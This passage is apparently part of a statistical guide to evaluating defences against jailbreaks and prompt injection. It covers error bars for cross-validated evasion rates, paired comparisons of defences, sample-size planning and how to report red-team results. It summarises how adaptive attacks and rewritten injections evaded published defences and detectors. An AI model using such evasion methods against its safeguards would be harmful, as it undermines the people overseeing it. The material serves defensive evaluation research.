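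Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to overcome each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences add instructions or markers to help a model ignore commands hidden in documents. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

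Detectors have the same weakness. Biswas used a program with no access to the detectors' internal workings to rewrite prompt injections as innocent-looking prose. The rewritten attacks evaded the detectors nearly every time. Some no longer worked on the target model, but others still did.

The evasion rate from held-out families is best read as a minimum for an adaptive attacker, who can always use the same attacks as one who doesn't adapt. A low rate means the detector handles unfamiliar attacks of the kinds in the dataset. To find out how it handles adaptive attackers, the team has to let testers attack the finished detector, see its verdicts and keep trying.

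## Comparing two defences and putting an interval on a cross-validated rate

Cross-validation gives a single evasion rate, which also needs an error bar. The intervals for fixed systems don't apply directly, because each attack also helps train the detectors tested on other attacks.

In the earlier example, 12 of 60 independent attacks got through, an evasion rate of 20%, and the attacks were split into ten folds of six. Suppose the folds contained 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 of the 12 successful attacks. The fold rates then have a standard deviation of 17.2 percentage points. A common shortcut is to treat them as ten independent measurements and divide this standard deviation by √10, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points.

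But any two of the detectors share 48 of their 54 training attacks. If the dataset happens to include a few odd attacks that distort the fitting, nearly all ten detectors will be worse than usual, and their rates will be too high. The scatter between folds doesn't measure this shared error.

### Three parts of the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the cross-validated rate into three parts. With n attacks in folds of m, it is

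σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

Here σ² is the variance of one attack's outcome. In the second part, ω is the covariance between the outcomes of two attacks in the same fold, which face the same detector. In the third, γ is the covariance between the outcomes of two attacks in different folds. The detectors they face share training data, and each attack helps train the detector that the other faces.

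Even a tiny γ matters because it applies to so many pairs of attacks. At an evasion rate of 20%, σ² is 0.16. If ω and γ are both 0.002, the correlation between two outcomes is only about 0.01, yet the standard error rises from 5.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

The fold-score formula leaves out the covariance γ. An error that shifts every fold rate by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, so on average the formula underestimates the variance by exactly γ. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) attributes the bias to the same covariance.

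#### Why no formula can fix this in general

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the held-out errors from one cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible distribution. To estimate γ, an analyst has to multiply the outcomes of attacks from different folds. These products average γ + μ², where μ is the expected evasion rate, so the analyst must subtract μ². But the analyst has only an estimate of μ, and the square of that estimate exceeds μ² on average by the estimate's variance, which is the quantity the analyst is trying to find.

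One dataset can't show how much cross-validation results vary between datasets, just as one tester's results can't show how much testers differ. Reassigning the same attacks to new folds doesn't help, as Bengio and Grandvalet point out, and leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem.

The theorem doesn't rule out a good estimate in a particular case, but the bias can be large. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations with linear regression, γ contributed a great deal to the variance when samples were small. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even in larger samples. The theorem doesn't cover every way of splitting the data. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) describes cases in which an unbiased estimate exists for a procedure that uses every possible split of a given size, though there are usually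 far too many such splits to run.

### Widening the interval by a fixed factor

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction. If s is the standard deviation of the results from k splits, the corrected standard error is

s × √( 1/k + test size / training size ).

With ten folds of six attacks, the sum under the square root is 1/10 + 6/54, or 0.211, compared with 0.1 in the uncorrected formula. This makes the standard error about 1.45 times as large, raising it from 5.4 to 7.9 percentage points in the example. With the t-multiplier for ten results (2.26), the 95% interval widens from 8%–32% to 2%–38%.

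The extra term comes from assuming that the results of two splits have a correlation equal to the share of data in the test set, here 10%. The term doesn't shrink as the team adds splits. With 100 random splits, the uncorrected standard error would be a tenth of s, and with more splits it would approach zero. The corrected standard error would still be about a third of s, because every split reuses the same data.

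Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, so for k-fold it is a rule of thumb. The correction factor depends only on the sizes of the training and test sets, so it is the same for a stable detector as for one that changes completely when a single prompt is removed. The correction is also biased. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) recounts Nadeau and Bengio's proof that no general unbiased estimator of the usual kind exists for random splits either. Still, the correction is easy to compute, and an analyst who has only the fold scores should use it.

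### Which detector the interval describes

Cross-validation estimates an average over detectors fitted to many datasets, but a team may care more about the one detector it is about to deploy. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the standard result that, for independent data, the estimate of this average is unbiased at the training size used.

Cross-validation may reveal little about that detector. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is independent of the fitted model's true error once the input features are fixed. Cross-validating on a second dataset with the same features and new outcomes would be just as informative about the first model. The proof covers only this case, but in their simulations with logistic regression the two errors were only weakly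 correlated. A team with an unusually low cross-validated evasion rate therefore has little reason to think that its detector is better than others fitted in the same way.

Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, argues that an interval should allow for a different training set, although developers of medical tests sometimes object that their classifier is "frozen" and only the test cases would change. Yousef's reason is that developers keep adding data and updating their algorithms, so performance can drift well outside an interval that covers only the test cases. The same seems true of a jailbreak detector, which a team will probably refit whenever testers find new attacks.

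Yousef found that training variation outweighed test variation in comparisons of competing classifiers. The belief that training variation is negligible comes from the case of normally distributed data and a nearly optimal classifier, where its contribution shrinks with the square of the training-set size. Yousef warns against relying on this result for other classifiers.

The ordinary standard error has one legitimate use, which is to put an interval on the average performance of the k models fitted in a given cross-validation run. O'Connell and Speiser note that Bayle and colleagues (2020) built a valid interval for that average from the variance of the held-out losses. For the 60 attacks, those models are the ten cross-validation detectors, which the team will throw away.

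### Measuring the error with nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues propose estimating the error of cross-validation by running it on part of the data and checking the result against the rest. They call this nested cross-validation, the same name as the tuning method described earlier, but here it is used to produce an interval. With ten folds, it works as follows.

1. Set one fold aside. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, holding out each in turn, and record the estimated evasion rate.
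2. Fit a detector to all nine folds and record its evasion rate on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two rates. Call this a.
4. Take the variance of the outcomes in the fold set aside and divide it by the number of attacks in that fold. Call this b.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random assignments to folds. The average of a minus the average of b estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

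The difference in step 3 combines error in the cross-validated estimate with noise from the small size of the held-out fold. The attacks in that fold were not used for fitting, so b is a sound estimate of the noise, and subtracting it leaves the error in the cross-validated estimate.

The result applies to a dataset with nine tenths of the attacks, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by 0.9. They also keep the standard error between the ordinary one and √10 times it, because a noisy estimate could otherwise be absurd or even negative. The procedure doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because it uses many more fits than one cross-validation and its exact guarantee is for the slightly smaller dataset.

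One simulation used 90 observations with 1,000 features each, roughly the situation of a team fitting a detector to text embeddings of 120 prompts. Ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Widening them by Nadeau and Bengio's factor of 1.45 would have made up much of the difference, but not all of it.

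The following table gives results from some of their other simulations. All the intervals should have missed 10% of the time.

| Simulation | Ordinary intervals missed | Nested intervals missed | Width of nested relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 observations, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 observations, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
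| Sparse logistic regression, 200 observations, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse linear regression, 100 observations, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

Nested cross-validation is clearly better, though its intervals still missed a little too often in the second row. The amount of widening needed also varied from one simulation to another, so no fixed factor can match it.

The main obstacle is computation. Each random assignment to ten folds takes 100 fits, and Bates and colleagues averaged over 200 random splits. Running that many fits is easy with logistic regression but infeasible with most fine-tuned language models. Other methods are valid in large samples if the fitting is stable, but Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how those results relate to small samples.

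### Intervals when attacks come in families

All of these methods assume that attacks are independent. When they aren't, the team can use grouped folds and treat each held-out family's evasion rate as one observation.

Suppose the invented template-matching detector is tested on the 12 families of the running example. All five variants evade it in seven families, one of five evades it in another, and none evade it in the remaining four. The overall evasion rate is 36 of 60, or 60%. The mean of the 12 family rates has a standard error of 14.4 points, and the t-interval runs from 28% to 92%.

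Even this interval is too narrow, because it ignores the training data that the 12 detectors share. Applying Nadeau and Bengio's factor, again about 1.45, gives an interval from 14% to more than 100%. The correction is rougher here than before, because it was not designed for grouped folds or for so few of them. Still, it suggests that 12 families may support little more than the conclusion that this detector misses a substantial share of new ideas.

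Nested cross-validation can be adapted in the same way if every split keeps families together. Each held-out fold then needs at least two families, because b must be estimated from the variance between families. With 12 families, the team could use six folds of two, which leaves only eight families for each inner training set. Bates and colleagues tested the method on independent observations, so this version may not have the coverage reported in their table.

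#### Resampling families and refitting

Another option is to bootstrap the whole procedure. The team draws 12 families at random with replacement, then repeats the tuning, threshold setting and cross-validation with grouped folds. It does this several hundred times and uses the standard deviation of the resulting evasion rates as the standard error. Because the team refits the detectors on each drawn dataset, the standard error includes variation from training as well as testing.

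The copies of a family need careful handling. A random draw usually includes some families twice or more and omits others. If the team treats the copies as separate families, it may hold out one copy and train on another. The chance that a held-out family has a copy among the other 11 draws is

1 − (11/12)¹¹ = 62%.

The invented detector flags everything from a family it has trained on, so its evasion rate on those families would be 0%. The average bootstrap estimate would fall from 60% to about 23%, and the interval would be in the wrong place. To prevent this, the team should keep each copy's original family label and use those labels to build all the folds, including the inner folds used for tuning.

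Keeping copies together leaves another, smaller bias. A draw contains only about eight different families on average, so the detectors see less variety in training and tend to miss more. The team should therefore centre the interval on its original estimate and take only the spread from the bootstrap. With a dozen families, the spread will probably be somewhat too small, as it was for the cluster bootstrap on fixed systems.

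If refitting takes too much computation, the team can resample the held-out predictions instead, as Tsamardinos and colleagues do to correct for tuning. On real datasets, their intervals were accurate or somewhat too wide. A red team would have to resample whole families of predictions. But the detectors stay the same in every draw, so this method cannot directly measure how much a new training set would change them.

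#### Too few testers for an interval

If the claim is about new testers, the running example has only four observations. Suppose the evasion rates with each tester held out are 100%, 93%, 80% and 47%, which average 80%. The t-interval runs from 42% to 118%, even before accounting for shared training data.

In this situation the team should skip the interval and report all four rates, with the number of attacks behind each. A reader can then see that the detector missed about half of one tester's attacks and nearly all of another's. The range from 47% to 100% describes these four testers and shouldn't be presented as a confidence interval, because a fifth tester's rate could easily fall below 47%.

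### Comparing two systems on the same attacks

Comparing two defences is often easier than estimating an absolute success rate. Suppose the team sends the 60 attacks from the running example to a second fixed system, such as the same model with a new system prompt.

| Family | Successes, first system | Successes, second system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A's second | 5 | 4 | 1 |
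| A's third | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B's first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other eight families | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 3 |

The success rate falls from 25% to 20%, a difference of 5 points. If the two rates came from separate sets of attacks, their variances would add up. The clustered standard errors are 0.116 for the first system and 0.091 for the second, so the standard error of the difference would be

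√( 0.116² + 0.091² ) = 0.147.

This is nearly three times the difference, but it doesn't account for both systems having faced the same attacks. Most of the uncertainty in each rate comes from which families the testers happened to think of. An unusually strong set of families would raise both rates and leave the difference about the same.

Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions, and summing the differences within clusters when questions are related. Here the average difference is 0.25 successes per family. Three families are 0.75 above that average and nine are 0.25 below it, so the squared distances add up to 2.25. The paired standard error is √2.25/60, or 0.025, about a sixth of the unpaired one.

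Pairing helps this much only because the two systems' results by family have a correlation above 0.99. When two rates have equal variances, pairing removes a share of the variance equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

The 95% interval depends on the method:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
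|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, by family | 14.7 points | −24 to 34 points |
| Paired, by family | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 9.9 points |
| Paired, by family, with 12/11 and t | 2.6 points | −0.7 to 10.7 points |
| Paired, by tester, with 4/3 and t | 5.0 points | −11 to 21 points |

The simple paired interval just excludes zero, and a hurried analyst might announce an improvement. With the correction for few clusters, it includes zero.

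An exact test is even less favourable. Chandrahas provides a paired permutation test, which flips the signs of the differences at random, much as the wild cluster bootstrap does. Only three families differ, so there are eight possible patterns of signs. Two of them give a result as extreme as the observed one, so such a result would occur by chance 25% of the time. Even if all the differences were in the same direction, at least six families would have to differ for the test to reach the usual 5% threshold. All three families that differ belong to tester A, so if the tester is the right unit, the team has only one piece of evidence.

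Pairing also requires attacks that don't favour either system. If A developed these prompts by trying them on the first system and rewording them until they worked, the prompts suit the first system better than the second. The 5-point improvement could disappear after A spends an afternoon working on the second system. The team can avoid this by writing the attacks without feedback from either system, or by having every tester attack both in random order and comparing the results tester by tester.

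### Comparing two fitted detectors

To compare two fitted detectors, the team should use the same grouped folds for both and take the difference in evasion rate on each held-out family. Suppose a second detector catches three of the seven families that the first missed completely and otherwise gives the same results. Its evasion rate is 35%, compared with 60% for the first.

The 25-point difference has a paired standard error of 13 points and a t-interval from −4 to 54 points. Using the same folds doesn't remove the problem of shared training data, and Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem covers differences between two methods as well as single rates. Nadeau and Bengio's factor widens the interval to between −17 and 67 points. The second detector is still the better choice if the team has to pick one today, but a report shouldn't claim that it has been shown to be better on new families.

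### More than two defences

Comparing five defences pairwise takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests share defences and attacks, so they aren't independent and the true figure will differ, but it will be well above 5%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by ten, the next by nine, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Only the comparisons before that point count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, so it suits early screening of many defences.

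Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Pairing the models' results by question might have separated some of those neighbours, but the scores for individual questions weren't public.

Red-team datasets are small enough that correcting for multiple comparisons can easily leave nothing significant. If six families all favour one defence, the sign-flipping test gives a p-value of 3.1%, which is no longer significant after correcting for even two comparisons. It is usually better to choose one main comparison before looking at the results, such as the new defence against the current one, and label the others exploratory.

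## Planning how many families, testers and variants to collect

The running example left most comparisons between defences unsettled, and collecting another 60 attacks might not have changed that. It depends on what the team collects. With k families of m variants each, the effective sample size (the number of attacks divided by the design effect) is

km / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

At ρ = 0.84, the example's 60 attacks in 12 families of 5 give about as much information as 14 independent attacks, while 60 attacks in 30 families of 2 would give about as much as 33. As the number of variants per family (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, where k is the number of families. For 12 families this limit is 14.3, so writing more variants of the same 12 ideas would tell the team almost nothing more about the target rate.

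To plan for a 95% interval that extends h either side of the rate, the team needs an effective sample size of

1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

For a rate near 25% and an h of 10 points, the team needs the equivalent of 72 independent attacks. It can get there with 72 families of one attack each or 63 families of five, which takes 315 attacks. The second option adds 243 attacks and reduces the number of families by only nine.

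A team that expects every attack to fail should instead plan for an upper bound on the success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent attacks are needed before a system with a true success rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of resisting them all. For a rate of one in 1,000, about 3,000 are needed. If variants within a family nearly always share an outcome, the team needs roughly that many families.

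For comparisons, Miller gives a sample-size formula that works with families as the unit:

families needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

Here v is the variance between families of the difference in success rate, and δ is the difference the team wants an 80% chance of detecting. In the earlier comparison of two fixed systems, v was 0.0082 and the difference was 5 points, so the formula gives 26 families. This is slightly too low. If a quarter of families favour the second system and the rest show no difference, a sample of 26 will contain fewer than the six differing families the sign-flipping test needs about a third of the time. With about 30 families, this would happen a fifth of the time.

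Chandrahas's Python package also has a sample-size function, but its ρ describes how similar item difficulty is for two models, so an analyst shouldn't enter an intraclass correlation as ρ.

### The cheapest number of variants per family

New ideas cost more than rewordings, so the design with the fewest attacks may not be the cheapest. Suppose it costs F to devise a family and V to write, send and judge each variant. A budget of B then buys k = B/(F + mV) families, and the variance of the success rate is

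p(1 − p)/B × (F + mV) × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is mVρ, which grows with m, and the other is F(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √( (F/V) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If a new family costs 20 times as much as a variant, the best number of variants per family is about 2 at ρ = 0.84 and about 13 at ρ = 0.1. The next table shows the approximate cost of reaching the 10-point interval, in multiples of the cost of one variant.

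| Variants per family | Families at ρ = 0.84 | Cost | Families at ρ = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1,512 | 72 | 1,512 |
| 2 | 66 | 1,452 | 40 | 880 |
| 5 | 63 | 1,575 | 20 | 500 |
| 13 | 61 | 2,013 | 12 | 396 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,050 | 9 | 450 |

The team doesn't need the exact optimum. At ρ = 0.84, five variants per family cost only 8% more than two. Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide how many measurements to take per patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a patient costs six times as much as a measurement, and the cheapest design takes four measurements from each patient. Taking three or five raises the total cost by 2% to 3%, but taking only one raises it by 45%.

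A wrong guess at ρ matters more. If the team assumes 0.1 and collects 12 families of 13, but ρ is really 0.84, its interval will be about ±23 points instead of ±10. The opposite mistake, collecting 66 families of 2 when ρ is 0.1, makes the interval narrower than planned but costs more than three times as much as necessary. A team that is unsure should therefore plan for a high ρ. The cheapest designs for ρ = 0.1 also have so few families that the usual interval is too narrow, so 20 families of 5 would be safer than 12 of 13.

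The formula assumes that unit costs are constant, but a team usually comes up with its first ideas faster than its thirtieth. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment*, a study of workplace measurements, found that when subjects differ a lot, the best plan is still to measure as many as possible once each, even if unit costs change. Changing costs matter most when subjects are similar and expensive to recruit.

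Some families are also quicker to vary than others. A program can fill a template's slot in a second, while a long conversation may take a tester an hour. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) shows that it makes sense to sample more from the less expensive clusters. A red team that samples more from the quicker families should weight the families when it calculates the rate, or the quicker ones will dominate it.

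Automation can also make families easier to collect, although it may change which attacks the rate describes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from combinations of 67 components, such as personas and text encodings. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided combinations. A plan based on random combinations would estimate the first rate very precisely but provide little information about the second.

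### When many variants are worth having

Many variants are useful when the team wants to learn about one family. To estimate what share of a template's wordings get past the model, with an interval of 10 points either side of a 50% success rate, the team needs about 96 variants.

Variants are also useful for training a detector, which has to recognize a known template after an attacker rewords it. If the 12 families are the whole population, going from 5 to 20 variants per family would halve the standard error, from 2.4 points to 1.2.

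At least some families need a second variant in any case, because the team can't estimate ρ by family from single attacks.

### What seven expert testers cost

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports the size and cost of a human red team used to test a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in images. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models that were carrying out banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence.

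| Unit | Cost | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | $2,860 | 21 hours, 413 submissions |
| One hour | $139 | 20 submissions |
| One submission | $6.90 | 3 minutes |
| One successful strategy | $52 | 7.5 submissions |

At these prices, a family that takes an hour to devise costs as much as 20 submissions, the ratio used above.

The overall success rate of 13% (386 of 2,894) combines four models with and without the defence, so it isn't the rate for any one system. The testers also adapted their attempts to the models' earlier responses. Kaur argues that an expert who does this for a hundred attempts has run one trial, since each attempt depends on the last. By that count, the exercise contains seven trials.

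Zhang and colleagues measured the defence by replaying all 386 successful strategies on 42 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A combination counts as broken if any strategy works on it. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Broken without the defence | Broken with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 of 42 | 3 of 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 of 42 | 9 of 42 |
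| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 42 | 5 of 42 |

Seven testers are enough to show that people can break the defence on all four models. Their results are also good evidence that the defence blocks most of these strategies on Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the improvement is only one combination. The 42 combinations aren't independent, because they come from at most five tasks and nine goals.

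The exercise can't show how well an eighth expert would do. The counts of broken combinations can only rise as more people contribute strategies, so they are minimums for a larger group of attackers. To estimate an average across experts, the team would need each tester's own success rate, and seven rates are a small sample. If those rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would extend 18.5 points either side of the average.

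With 18 testers it would extend about 10 points. At the same hourly rate, the $20,000 would pay 18 people for eight hours each, although recruiting and briefing them would cost extra. The result would also describe attackers who have eight hours instead of 21, and some attacks may take more than eight hours to find.

Kim and colleagues' study of stereotypes is at the other extreme, with 20 participants who averaged 4.1 attempts each. If attempts by the same tester had a correlation of 0.3 in both studies and every tester contributed equally, the 82 attempts would have an effective sample size of about 42, compared with 23 for the 2,894 submissions. The smaller dataset would have the larger effective sample size at any correlation above about 0.11. This compares only the studies' designs, because they attacked different things.

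### Separating the tester from the idea

In the running example, every family belongs to one tester, so the team can't tell whether A's attacks work because A is skilled or because A had three good ideas. It could find out with the same number of attacks by having each family's author write two of its five variants and the other three testers write one each. If the others' versions of A's ideas also work, the ideas explain the success. If only A's versions work, A's skill with wording probably matters more.

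In a crossed design like this, all the testers should also attack the same goals, or a tester with easy goals will look skilled. If each of t testers writes one variant of each of f families, the variance of the success rate is approximately

(tester variance)/t + (family variance)/f + (remaining variance)/(tf).

Suppose the tester variance is 0.04, the family variance is 0.06 and the remainder is 0.0875, which add up to the total variance for a 25% success rate.

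| Testers | Families | Attacks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 13.0 points |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 10.4 points |

More families don't reduce the first term, so four testers would leave a standard error of 10 points even with unlimited families. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that language models score. Some of the error comes from judges favouring particular systems, and only adding judges, not test items, can reduce it.

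The team can estimate the three variances from a pilot, then put them into the formula to compare designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this for evaluations that vary prompts and judges, but warns that the result depends on which prompts and judges are in the pilot. The result of a pilot with four testers likewise depends on which testers are in it, so the team should try several values for the tester variance.

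Testers also need the same written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an automated attacker 45 sets of instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad or very specific area of harm than when they named one in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included definitions of harm.

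The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because all 45 sets came from five original texts. Human testers may also respond differently. Still, using one set of instructions and publishing it takes no extra effort, and Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret the results without it.

### Why testers should work alone before they share

A crossed design requires testers to see one another's ideas, but they should first search alone, with private logs and no shared list of what works. Once they talk, their later ideas are no longer independent, and the team can't treat the testers as separate when calculating an interval. Kaur similarly defines an independent replication as one that starts from the beginning with a different person or random seed and shares nothing with the first attempt.

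Working alone also lets the team estimate how many ideas it has missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how biologists do this with animals, by marking one sample and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. The simplest estimate of the total is

(first count × second count) / (number in both).

Suppose one tester finds eight working ideas, another finds six, and four are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 6/4, or 12. The testers have found ten different ideas, so about two are missing. If they had shared notes, both lists might contain the same ten ideas, and the estimate would be ten, with none missing. The estimate also tends to be too low when some ideas are easier to find than others, because both testers find the easy ones.

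With more than two testers, the team can count the working families that only one tester found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses a similar count for software defects. It estimates how often a defect encountered by users will be one not yet found, by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. In simulations, the estimate was slightly too high on average, which is the safe direction. A red team can treat each tester's discovery of a working family as one encounter. In the running example, four families had any success and each was found by one tester, so the estimate is 4/4, or 100%, and the team has no sign that it is running out of working ideas.

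### Setting attacks aside for a final test

If the attacks will also train a detector, the team should pick some testers at random, before anyone sees any results, and reserve their attacks for a final test. Reserving the weakest testers would make the detector look better than it is. The reserved testers should work alone throughout, because any idea they share could end up in the training data. Whoever fits the detector shouldn't see the reserved attacks until the detector is finished.

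Reserved testers will probably reinvent some known templates, and the team should report those attacks separately. The number of new families limits what the team can claim about new ideas. If the detector catches every attack from 14 independent new families, the 95% upper bound on its evasion rate for new families is 19%, and with 29 families it is 10%. These bounds are too low if the families come from only two or three people with similar habits.

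Each time the team changes the detector in response to the final test, it needs new attacks for the next test. The reserved testers can then switch to adaptive attacks.

### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. None described the dependence between attacks, and only one gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. That was Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

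A short table would prevent most of these problems. Here it is for the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target rate | Chance that one attack by someone like these testers works on this model |
| Denominator | 15 successes in 60 attacks, each sent once and judged once |
| Families and testers | 12 families of 5, from 4 testers with 15 attacks each |
| ρ | 0.84 by family, 0.86 by tester |
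| Interval method | Bayesian cluster model by family, about 10% to 50%; too few testers for a useful interval |
| Held-out unit | None, because the system is fixed |

The interval in the table covers only new ideas from these four testers. That scope is narrower than the target rate in the first row, so the team should state this next to the number in the report. Kaur also recommends a model of this kind over using the effective sample size in an exact interval such as Clopper-Pearson, which requires a whole number of independent trials. For a fitted detector, the last row would name the family, tester or dataset that the team held out, and the denominator would be the number of attacks from those groups.
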